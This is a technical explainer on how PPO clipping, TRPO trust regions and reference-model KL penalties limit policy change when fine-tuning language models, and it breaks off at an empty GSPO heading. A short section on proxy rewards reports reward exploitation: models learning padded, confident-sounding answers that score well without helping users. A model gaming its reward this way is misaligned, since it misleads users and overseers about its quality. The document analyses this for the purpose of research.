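# How PPO clipping and trust regions limit policy change, compared with a reference-model KL penalty

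## The reward fine-tuning objective and the PPO training loop

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers later used it to fine-tune models that had already learned to predict text. They added a penalty on the distance between the model in training and a fixed copy of the model it started from, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Clipping, which was already part of PPO, restrains how far the model moves from the version that generated the latest batch of training text.

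Both restraints are used when a model is trained on scores for its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, associates RLHF mainly with style and preferences that are hard to state, and RLVR with gains in domains where a program can check the result.

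### Policies, rewards and the distance between two policies

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from text to probabilities is called a policy, written π. Given a prompt x, the policy produces a response y one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reward r(x, y) is normally one number for the finished response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, got these numbers for RLHF from reward models, which they trained as classifiers on human preference data, including about 112,000 pairs of dialogue responses from Anthropic. The reward model learns to score the response that people preferred above the one they rejected.

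Two quantities describe the shape of a policy. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of about 0.06. KL divergence compares the policy with another distribution, here a fixed reference model π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

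The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. The average runs over responses from π, the first argument, so the order of the arguments matters. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the reference model gives one of them 1% and the policy raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.61. If the reference model gives each token 50% and the policy lowers one to 1%, the divergence is about 0.64. This direction therefore penalises new behaviour more than lost behaviour. Lambert calls it the reverse KL and likewise notes that the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model.

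The logarithm of the ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so small differences accumulate. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. When training starts from the reference model, KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point.

### The objective and its ideal solution

The standard objective rewards high scores and subtracts a charge for drift:

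J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. The subtracted term is the reference KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets how much reward offsets each unit of divergence from the reference model. Instead of summing over all possible responses, trainers subtract β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from the reward of each sampled response. The expected value of that logarithm over the policy's own samples equals the divergence. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial in RLHF because the text loses coherence when training optimises the reward model's score alone.

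This objective has an exact best answer. For each prompt it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substituting this for r in the objective gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, though the result was already standard. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory of the 2000s, and notes that it was largely rediscovered in the fine-tuning literature.

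The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards higher-reward responses. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards one point apart. At β = 1, the ideal policy produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the ideal policy does too, whatever the reward.

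Any other policy π falls short of the best attainable value of J by β · KL(π ‖ π*), which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists as a standard fact. A real network trained on a finite number of samples will fall short by some amount. The formula for π* contains only the reward, the reference model and β. As long as β stays above zero, the learning rate, the batch size and PPO's clip range therefore affect how the policy approaches the optimum and how close it gets, but not the optimum itself.

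### One iteration of PPO

Training approaches the optimum by sampling responses from the policy and taking gradient steps that make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The advantage measures how good an action was as the reward that followed it minus a baseline, which estimates the reward expected at that point. Gradient steps push an action's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

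*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that alternates between collecting data and optimising on it. For a language model with a reference KL penalty, one iteration runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The trainer takes a snapshot of the current policy, the old policy π_old, and generates responses from it to a batch of prompts. It records the probability of each sampled token.
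2. **Score.** The reward model or automatic check scores each finished response. The reference model then processes the same text, and the trainer subtracts β · log(π_old/π_ref) at each token. Only the final token carries the score itself; every earlier token carries just its share of the penalty.
3. **Estimate advantages.** A further network, the critic or value function, predicts at each token the reward still to come. Comparing these predictions with what actually followed gives each token its own advantage.
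4. **Update.** The trainer divides the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, sometimes passing over the whole batch more than once.
5. **Renew.** The updated policy becomes the new old policy, and the next iteration begins with fresh responses.

With 512 responses, minibatches of 128 and a single pass, step 4 makes four updates. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. At the first update, the current policy and the old policy are identical. From the second onwards, the policy has changed since it generated the samples. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio, which is the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy. The ratio starts at 1 for every token in the batch, and PPO's clipped objective can drop a token's gradient once the ratio has left a narrow interval around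 1.

The critic is often as large as the policy, so it takes substantial memory and compute, and two widely used methods do without it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If two of four responses are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, and RLOO's are +2/3 and −2/3. Basic RLOO uses samples from the current policy and so has no probability ratio, though Lambert points out that its advantages would also work with PPO's clipping.

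### The old policy and the reference model

The policy, the old policy and (in the usual set-up) the reference model are identical at the first gradient step of a run, then diverge at very different rates.

| | Old policy, π_old | Reference model, π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The snapshot that generated the current batch | Usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning |
| How long it lasts | One batch | Usually the whole run |
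| Where it enters | The denominator of the probability ratio | The denominator inside the KL penalty |
| What it measures | Change since the batch began | Total drift |

The probability ratio measures change from the old policy, while the KL penalty measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.02, the old policy gives it 0.30 after many iterations, and the current policy has just moved it to 0.33. The probability ratio is 1.1, a 10% increase over the old policy. The KL deduction for that token, fixed when the trainer scored the batch, is β · log(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7β, because the old policy's probability was fifteen times the reference model's.

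The literature makes it easy to confuse the old policy, π_old, with the reference model, π_ref. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with a "KL penalty" and a coefficient β, but their penalty is KL(π_old ‖ π), which measures from the old policy, runs in the opposite direction to the reference-model penalty, and does not involve a fixed starting model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reference policy" for either policy. Ahmadian and colleagues add to their PPO formula a note that π_old is not the same as π_ref, evidently to prevent this confusion.

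GRPO combines clipping and a reference-model KL penalty in one formula. In the version in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), responses are sampled from π_old, the clipped term uses the probability ratio π/π_old, and β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is subtracted. Because this penalty is part of the objective, it changes with every minibatch step, whereas PPO's penalty is part of a reward that stays fixed for the whole batch. The divergence should be averaged over responses from the current policy, but the samples come from the old one. Zhang and colleagues show that an exact estimate needs the KL term to be weighted by the probability ratio, and that GRPO omits this weight. GRPO's gradient is therefore not, in general, the gradient of the objective it appears to optimise.

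Clipping and the reference KL penalty also differ in memory use. PPO for language models keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. The old policy doesn't have to be kept as a fifth, because the ratio requires only the token probabilities recorded during sampling. Dropping the reference KL penalty removes the need for the reference model, which gives trainers a reason to try it regardless of any effect on learning.

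### When the reward is only a stand-in

In RLHF, the reward r that training optimises is a proxy reward. It is an imperfect substitute for the gold reward, which measures what training is meant to improve, such as how helpful people find the answers. Reward exploitation occurs when the proxy reward rises but the gold reward stays the same or falls.

Lambert gives the familiar example of models that learn to write verbose, confident-sounding responses, which score well without helping the user more. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that has learned to pad its answers may earn high proxy rewards on new prompts too, because the proxy itself rewards padding. RLVR does not entirely remove the gap between reward and quality, since a check of only the final number gives full reward to a correct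 answer reached by faulty reasoning.

The formula for π* shows how the reference KL penalty limits the effect of reward differences. Suppose two answers are equally helpful and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher. The ideal policy writes the longer answer 1.6 times as often as the shorter one at β = 1, and about 150 times as often at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how much probability a difference in score can move, whether or not the higher score is deserved, so a large β holds back real improvement as well as padding.

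Lambert reports that many RLVR projects have nonetheless switched off the reference KL penalty. Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the objective. Any policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses is then optimal, however different those responses are from what the starting model would have written. The training loop still uses the old policy, the probability ratio and the clip range.

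## Trust-region steps: bounding the divergence from the previous policy

A policy gradient estimated from one batch of samples predicts how the reward changes when the policy moves slightly away from the one that produced the samples. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, limits the size of this move by capping the step KL, the KL divergence between the old policy and the updated one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives the method from a lower bound on performance and tests it on simulated robots and Atari games.

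### Why samples mislead after a large step

Suppose a policy samples two tokens, each of which is A with probability p and B otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is A. Its expected reward is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.2 this is 0.32 and its slope is 1.2, so a gradient ascent step increases p. Extrapolating along that slope gives the predicted gains below.

| New p | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
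|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | −0.14 |

A small step achieves most of the predicted gain, but the largest step lowers the reward. In the old policy's samples, an A was usually paired with a B, so writing more As seemed to increase the reward. At p = 0.9, an A is usually paired with another A and earns nothing.

Longer responses have the same problem. The samples show how good each token was when the old policy wrote the rest of the response. The probability ratio corrects for the change in that token's own probability, but not for changes in the rest of the response.

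### The surrogate objective and the improvement bound

TRPO's surrogate objective is a stand-in for the true objective that the trainer can compute from old samples. Let η(π) be the policy's expected total reward. Work on robot control usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, with γ slightly below 1. A state s is the situation in which the policy acts (for a language model, the prompt and the text so far), and an action a is what it does there (the next token). The surrogate is

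L(π) = η(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · A_old(s, a)

Here ρ_old(s) is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits state s, and A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a when the old policy chooses all later actions. The formula uses the new policy's action probabilities but keeps the old policy's state frequencies, so the trainer can estimate the sum by averaging the probability ratio times the advantage over the existing samples. The surrogate has the same value and gradient as η at π = π_old.

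The improvement bound limits the error away from that point:

η(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)), with C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)²

The subtracted term allows for the worst case. It is C times the step KL in the state where the policy changed most. C grows with A_max, the largest advantage in absolute value, and with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter (100 at γ = 0.99).

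In the proof, the two policies act with the same random numbers, so they usually pick the same action. Let α be the largest chance, in any state, that they pick different ones. This chance equals the total variation distance between their action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement between the policies but not for later ones, so an error takes at least two disagreements and is of order α². KL divergence is never smaller than the square of total variation, so it can replace α² in the bound. In the two-token example, a change of Δ in p is a total variation of Δ, and the gap between predicted and actual gain is exactly 2Δ².

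At π = π_old, the KL term in the bound is zero and the right-hand side equals η(π_old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore perform better than the old one. Maximising the right-hand side at every iteration would never reduce performance, provided the advantages were exact.

### Why the theoretical penalty is too cautious

At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues note that such a coefficient would make the steps very small, and they don't use it.

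The formula is unusable for language models because trainers normally set γ = 1 (no discounting), which makes C infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a permitted radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the guarantee then holds only if the policy doesn't change. The paper therefore keeps the structure of a trust region but treats its radius as a setting to tune.

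A bound based on response length avoids the infinity. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives one for responses of up to T tokens, with an error allowance proportional to T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out a bound of this kind for rewards between 0 and 1 and a step KL of at most 0.0001 at every token. With 4,096 tokens, the allowance is 1,677, far above the maximum reward of 1. With 100 tokens, the same formula gives 0.99. If the KL for the whole response is also assumed to be 0.01, the paper's own sharper bounds reduce the 4,096-token allowance to 8.2, which still exceeds the maximum reward.

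Changes to early tokens also do more damage than changes to later ones, because they alter the context for everything that follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens and adds a budget for the change accumulated over the text so far.

### How TRPO computes a step

TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint:

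maximise L(π) subject to E_s[KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))] ≤ δ

In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues chose a constraint over a penalty because they found it hard to pick a penalty coefficient that worked reliably. They limited the average KL over states that the old policy visited, because limiting the maximum would impose a separate constraint in every state. Their robot experiments set the limit, δ, to 0.01.

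Averaging the KL gives up the formal guarantee. As Li and colleagues point out, a context that arises once in a thousand responses can have a KL of 1 while contributing only 0.001 to the average. Averaging seems to have done little harm in the original experiments. The maximum-KL version was tractable only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version.

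To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates both parts of it for a small change Δ in the network's parameters:

L ≈ η(π_old) + gᵀΔ

mean step KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ

Here g is the policy gradient, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the policy's probabilities change as each combination of parameters moves. The KL has no linear term because it is at its minimum, zero, when Δ = 0. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a tutorial that shares its title with the original paper, gives the exact solution of the approximate problem:

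Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Compared with g, it moves less in directions where a small parameter change alters the policy a lot, and more in directions where the same change has little effect. The square root scales the step so that the approximate KL equals δ. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply g by ten and divide the square root by ten, leaving the step unchanged.

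A network with thousands of parameters has a Fisher matrix F with millions of entries, so TRPO never builds it. Instead, TRPO finds F⁻¹g with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that needs only products of F with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations quite effective. They estimated F from a tenth of the data, so the ten products together took about as much computation as the gradient on all the data.

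The last stage is a line search, which starts with the full step and shortens it until the actual KL is within δ and the actual surrogate has improved. Without this search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance.

### A worked example with two actions

Distance in parameters is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. The lecture slides *Advanced Policy Gradients* (Pore, 2026) use a policy with one parameter, θ, to show that small parameter changes can have unexpectedly large effects. The policy chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and action 2 otherwise. Adding 1 to θ raises p from 0.50 to 0.73, but if p is already 0.990, the same change raises it only to 0.996.

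For this policy, F = p(1 − p). With only one parameter, the size of the gradient cancels out, so the step length is √(2δ / (p(1 − p))) and the gradient's sign gives the direction. At p = 0.5 with δ = 0.01, the step length is √(0.02/0.25), about 0.28. If action 1 has the positive advantage, p rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. The actual KL is 0.00996, just under δ, so the line search accepts the full step.

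If p = 0.99 and action 1 has the negative advantage, the formula gives a step that lowers the logit by 1.42, which would take p to 0.960. The actual KL would be 0.017, well over the limit, because the quadratic approximation is poor so far from the starting point. OpenAI's implementation multiplies a rejected step by 0.8. The line search accepts the smaller step, which takes p to 0.969 with a KL of 0.0096.

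The theoretical penalty would have moved this policy much less. Suppose the policy starts at p = 0.5 and faces the same choice at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives 0, and γ = 0.99. Maximising the original bound then moves the logit by about 0.005, which is 1/56 of TRPO's step.

TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits for simulated robots. A version that used the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient, chosen from values a factor of three apart, failed to make the hopper or the walker move forward. The policies in these experiments had between 364 and 8,206 parameters. For language models, Qi and colleagues describe TRPO's need for second-order information (the matrix F) as an obstacle to scaling. Schulman and colleagues also write in the PPO paper that TRPO is incompatible with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training,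 and with sharing parameters between the policy and the critic.

### PPO's adaptive KL penalty

The KL penalty in the PPO paper is a softer version of TRPO's constraint and needs only ordinary gradients. With λ in place of the paper's β, the objective is

E[(π/π_old) · A_old − λ · KL(π_old ‖ π)]

Under the same approximations as before, the step that maximises the penalised objective is F⁻¹g/λ. It has the same direction as TRPO's step, but its length depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the step and quadruples the step KL. A fixed λ can therefore permit steps of very different sizes as training goes on.

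Schulman and colleagues adjust λ to hold the step KL near a target, d_targ. After several passes of gradient steps on a batch, the trainer measures the mean step KL, d, and applies two rules:

- If d is below d_targ/1.5, halve λ.
- If d is above 1.5 · d_targ, double λ.

With a target divergence of 0.01, the penalty coefficient λ stays the same while the measured divergence d is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. Outside that range λ changes, but the new value applies only to the next batch. PPO therefore keeps an update that moved the policy too far, whereas TRPO's line search would have shortened it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes divergences far from the target as rare.

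On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the adaptive penalty averaged between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target. Fixed penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.72 over coefficients from 0.3 to 10, so adapting the coefficient improved only slightly on the best fixed value. Clipping reached 0.82 at its best setting and became the standard form of PPO.

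Some clipped versions of PPO still monitor the KL divergence from the old policy. The implementation in OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* stops taking gradient steps on a batch once the mean KL passes a threshold.

### Mirror descent policy optimization

Mirror descent is a general optimisation method that repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a charge for distance from the current point. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, turned it into a reinforcement learning algorithm, MDPO. At iteration k, with the old policy written π_k, the trainer maximises

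E_s[ E_{a∼π}[A_k(s, a)] − (1/t_k) · KL(π ‖ π_k) ]

The step size t_k falls steadily from 1 towards 0 over training. The objective is close to PPO's adaptive-penalty objective, but it uses the KL in the opposite direction. The coefficient also follows a schedule instead of reacting to the measured KL, and each gradient step uses the whole batch instead of a minibatch.

If the policy could take any form, the update would have an exact solution:

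π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(t_k · A_k(s, a))

This solution has the same form as the ideal policy π* under a reference KL penalty, with the old policy in place of the reference model and the advantage in place of the reward. Each solution becomes the old policy for the next step, so the exponential factors multiply across steps.

A real network only approximates this solution, by taking several gradient steps per iteration. A single step would ignore the KL penalty, because the gradient of the KL term is zero at π = π_k, which makes the first step the same as a plain policy gradient step. Tomar and colleagues found that ten steps per iteration worked best across their tasks and that a single step did worse.

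"Mirror Descent Policy Optimization" reports that MDPO matches or beats TRPO on every task, and concludes that strong performance doesn't require a hard constraint. Its results for the best-tuned versions, averaged over five runs, are more mixed. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on four of six robot tasks. MDPO is clearly ahead on Ant, a four-legged robot, but clearly behind on Humanoid, where it scores 3,234 to TRPO's 4,414. This rough parity still shows that a soft penalty can provide much of the benefit of TRPO's constraint.

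### How a step penalty differs from a reference KL penalty

Unlike the reference KL penalty, these penalties also have zero gradient at the start of each batch. For example, if the reference model chooses action 1 with probability 0.50 and training has already raised this to 0.95, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.49 nats. At the first gradient step of the next batch, a reference KL penalty pulls the policy back towards 0.50, while a penalty on the step KL has no effect until the policy has moved.

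The two penalties can change in opposite directions. If the policy moves back from 0.95 to 0.90, its drift falls from 0.49 to 0.37, which lowers the reference KL penalty. The step KL rises from zero to 0.017, which raises PPO's adaptive penalty, and TRPO with δ = 0.01 would reject the move as too big. When the trainer takes its next snapshot at 0.90, the step KL returns to zero, but the drift is still 0.37.

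## Ratio clipping, step by step

PPO's clipped objective limits policy change one token at a time. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This method does not require measuring a divergence or solving a constrained problem.

Write w for the probability ratio π/π_old of a sampled token, and A for its advantage. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues maximise the average over all sampled tokens of

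min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function leaves w unchanged inside the clip range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.8. The PPO paper compared ε values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on simulated robots, and 0.2 scored best. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for the language-model training library verl, still lists 0.2 as the default.

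### Which gradients survive

The objective affects training only through its gradient. Since π_old stays fixed for the whole batch, the gradient of w is w · ∇log π, where ∇log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. Each token therefore contributes

M · w · A · ∇log π

to the update, where the mask M is either 1 or 0. The table shows the mask for ε = 0.2.

| | w below 0.8 | w from 0.8 to 1.2 | w above 1.2 |
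|---|---|---|---|
| A positive (raise the probability) | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| A negative (lower the probability) | Dropped | Kept | Kept |

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits the mask into two tests. The proximity test checks whether w is outside the clip range, and the direction test checks whether the token's own gradient would push w further from 1. PPO drops the gradient only if both conditions hold, so a token outside the clip range doesn't always count towards the clip fraction.

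The mask cuts tokens off abruptly at the clipping threshold. With a positive advantage and a threshold of 1.2, a token at w = 1.199 contributes to the gradient with a weight of 1.199, while a token at w = 1.201 contributes nothing.

### Why the objective takes a minimum

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 but its ratio has fallen to 0.7 because updates for other tokens made it less likely. The unclipped term is 0.7 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still varies with w, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. If the ratio were 1.3, the minimum would be the clipped term, 1.2, which is constant and has no gradient.

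Without the minimum, the objective would be constant both above and below the clip range. The token at 0.7 would get no gradient to correct it, even though its probability had moved the wrong way. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one because it leaves out changes in the ratio that would improve the objective but includes those that would worsen it. The bound applies only to the surrogate, so unlike the bound behind TRPO, it gives no guarantee about the policy's true reward.

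The corrective gradients also vary greatly in strength, because each is multiplied by the weight w. A positive-advantage token that has fallen to a tenth of its old probability gets a weight of 0.1, so the correction weakens as the token's probability falls. A negative-advantage token that has become ten times as likely gets a weight of 10.

### What clipping leaves unrestrained

At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, however narrow the clip range. If the trainer takes only one update per batch, clipping never has an effect, provided that the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

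Clipping doesn't limit the size of that first update either. If the update raises the probability of a positive-advantage action from 0.50 to 0.73, the ratio is 1.46, above the clipping threshold of 1.2, and PPO still keeps the step.

At the second update, PPO drops this action's gradient, so nothing in the action's own term pulls its ratio back towards 1.2. The slope of the clipped objective is zero at a ratio of 1.46, just as it is at 1.21. A penalty on the step KL would pull the policy back more strongly the further it had moved. Wang and colleagues add a similar pull to PPO by reversing the slope outside the clip range.

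A clipped token's probability can also keep changing, because all tokens share the network's parameters. Suppose the word "therefore" appears in two sampled responses, with a positive advantage in both and ratios of 1.25 and 1.10. PPO drops the gradient for the first occurrence and keeps it for the second. But the update that makes "therefore" more likely in the second response will probably also make it more likely in the first, pushing that ratio above 1.25.

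Wang and colleagues prove that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves the clipped ratio further out. In a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum can have the same effect, because the optimiser keeps applying part of the earlier gradients after PPO has started to drop new ones. Zhou and colleagues, who replace PPO's ratio test with a divergence test, acknowledge that their mask has this limitation too, because it is applied to each token's gradient separately, while the update adds up the gradients of the whole batch.

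### The speed limit of an exact cap

Suppose, despite all this, that clipping did hold every ratio inside the clip range. With ε = 0.2, a probability could then rise by at most 20% per iteration, and by a factor of at most 1.2^k over k iterations. For a response that counts as a single action with a single ratio:

- Going from 0.001 to 0.5 is a 500-fold increase. It takes at least ln 500 / ln 1.2 = 34.1 iterations, so 35.
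- Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes at least ln 1.8 / ln 1.2 = 3.2 iterations, so 4.

Most of the time is spent making a rare response less rare, because the first iteration can add only 0.0002 to a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.1 to a probability of 0.5.

Once a response's probability is above 0.5, the lower end of the clip range becomes the tighter limit. While that response rises from 0.5 to 0.9, all the others together fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If none of them can lose more than 20% of its probability per iteration, this takes 8 iterations instead of 4.

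In language models, PPO clips the probability ratio of each token separately, so the allowed changes multiply across the response. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a response with a probability of about 0.001. For the whole response to reach 0.5, each token has to rise to about 0.933. If the alternatives to each token can lose at most 20% of their probability per iteration, this takes 10 iterations, compared with 35 if the whole response counts as a single action. Even an exact cap on the change in each token would therefore limit the change in the response only loosely, and more loosely for longer responses.

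### Dual clipping

When the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, PPO keeps the gradient and sets no upper limit on its weight. If the current policy is 50 times as likely to take an action as the policy that sampled it, that sample enters the update with a weight of 50. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an agent to play one-on-one matches of the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their distributed system learned from samples from various older policies, so some ratios were very large.

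Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, changes the objective for negative advantages to

max( min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), c · A )

with c = 3. Once w exceeds 3, the value stays at 3A and the gradient is zero. The dropped gradient would have moved the ratio back towards 1, so dual clipping gives up a useful correction to avoid an oversized one.

There is little direct evidence that dual clipping helps. Ye and colleagues tested other parts of their system separately, but not dual clipping. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) compared PPO with and without dual clipping on the same game and found the dual-clipped version slightly better. Dual clipping is nonetheless now used with language models, and verl sets c to 3 by default.

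*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that large negative updates do more harm under GRPO than under PPO. GRPO has no critic to evaluate tokens separately, so a sound reasoning step in a failed answer gets a negative advantage, and a high ratio can then cause the update to suppress that step strongly. The paper's method lowers the cap from 3 to 1.2 and removes the gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is below 0.8.

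A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way was correct on 20.7% of attempts across three sets of competition problems, compared with 17.5% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model also did significantly better than one trained with standard dual clipping.

When all its limits are set to 0.2, Liu and Chen's objective is clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A. This is PPO without the minimum, the version that performed extremely badly for Wang and colleagues. The value of the minimum evidently depends on the training set-up. Removing it may have done little harm in the language-model runs because ratios seldom ended up on the wrong side of the clip range, where the minimum provides corrective gradients. Neither paper tests this explanation.

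### CISPO

Clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization (CISPO) caps a token's weight but keeps its gradient. The AI company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, after finding that GRPO failed to encourage long chains of reasoning. MiniMax's controlled experiments pointed to clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often signal a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the starting model. The first update on a batch tended to give them high ratios, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so these words could miss most of the training.

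CISPO's objective for each token is

sg( min(w, 1 + ε_high) ) · A · log π

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the optimiser treats the capped weight as a constant. The gradient is min(w, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇log π, which doesn't vanish at any ratio. The general formula also allows a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax did not use one. The next table gives the weight on A · ∇log π under each rule, with 1.2 as an illustrative cap for CISPO.

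| Advantage and ratio | PPO | Dual clipping | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive, w = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Negative, w = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative, w = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Negative, w = 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.2 |

In the last row, CISPO avoids PPO's oversized weight but keeps the correction that dual clipping drops. In the second and third rows, it keeps pushing ratios away from 1 where PPO would stop. When the advantage is negative, this push weakens as the ratio falls, because the weight falls too, but when the advantage is positive, the weight stays at the cap however high the ratio climbs. CISPO therefore limits how much one token can contribute to an update, but doesn't limit how far that token's probability can move. *MiniMax-M1* describes CISPO as abandoning the trust region constraint. MiniMax also left out the reference KL penalty.

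In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half the training steps. DAPO is a GRPO variant with a higher upper clip limit. The comparison used one benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. MiniMax kept CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

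Experiments by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team in *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) also suggest that clipping discards useful gradients. The team multiplied ratios by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 while training with DAPO. When the noise affected both the mask (the choice of which tokens to drop) and the weight, training became unstable and entropy collapsed. When only the weight was noisy, peak accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 40%, versus 37% for ordinary DAPO. Training thus tolerated errors in the weights far better than errors in the mask. Further tests traced the gain to tokens just outside the clip range, and the team's method readmits some of these at random.

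### GSPO

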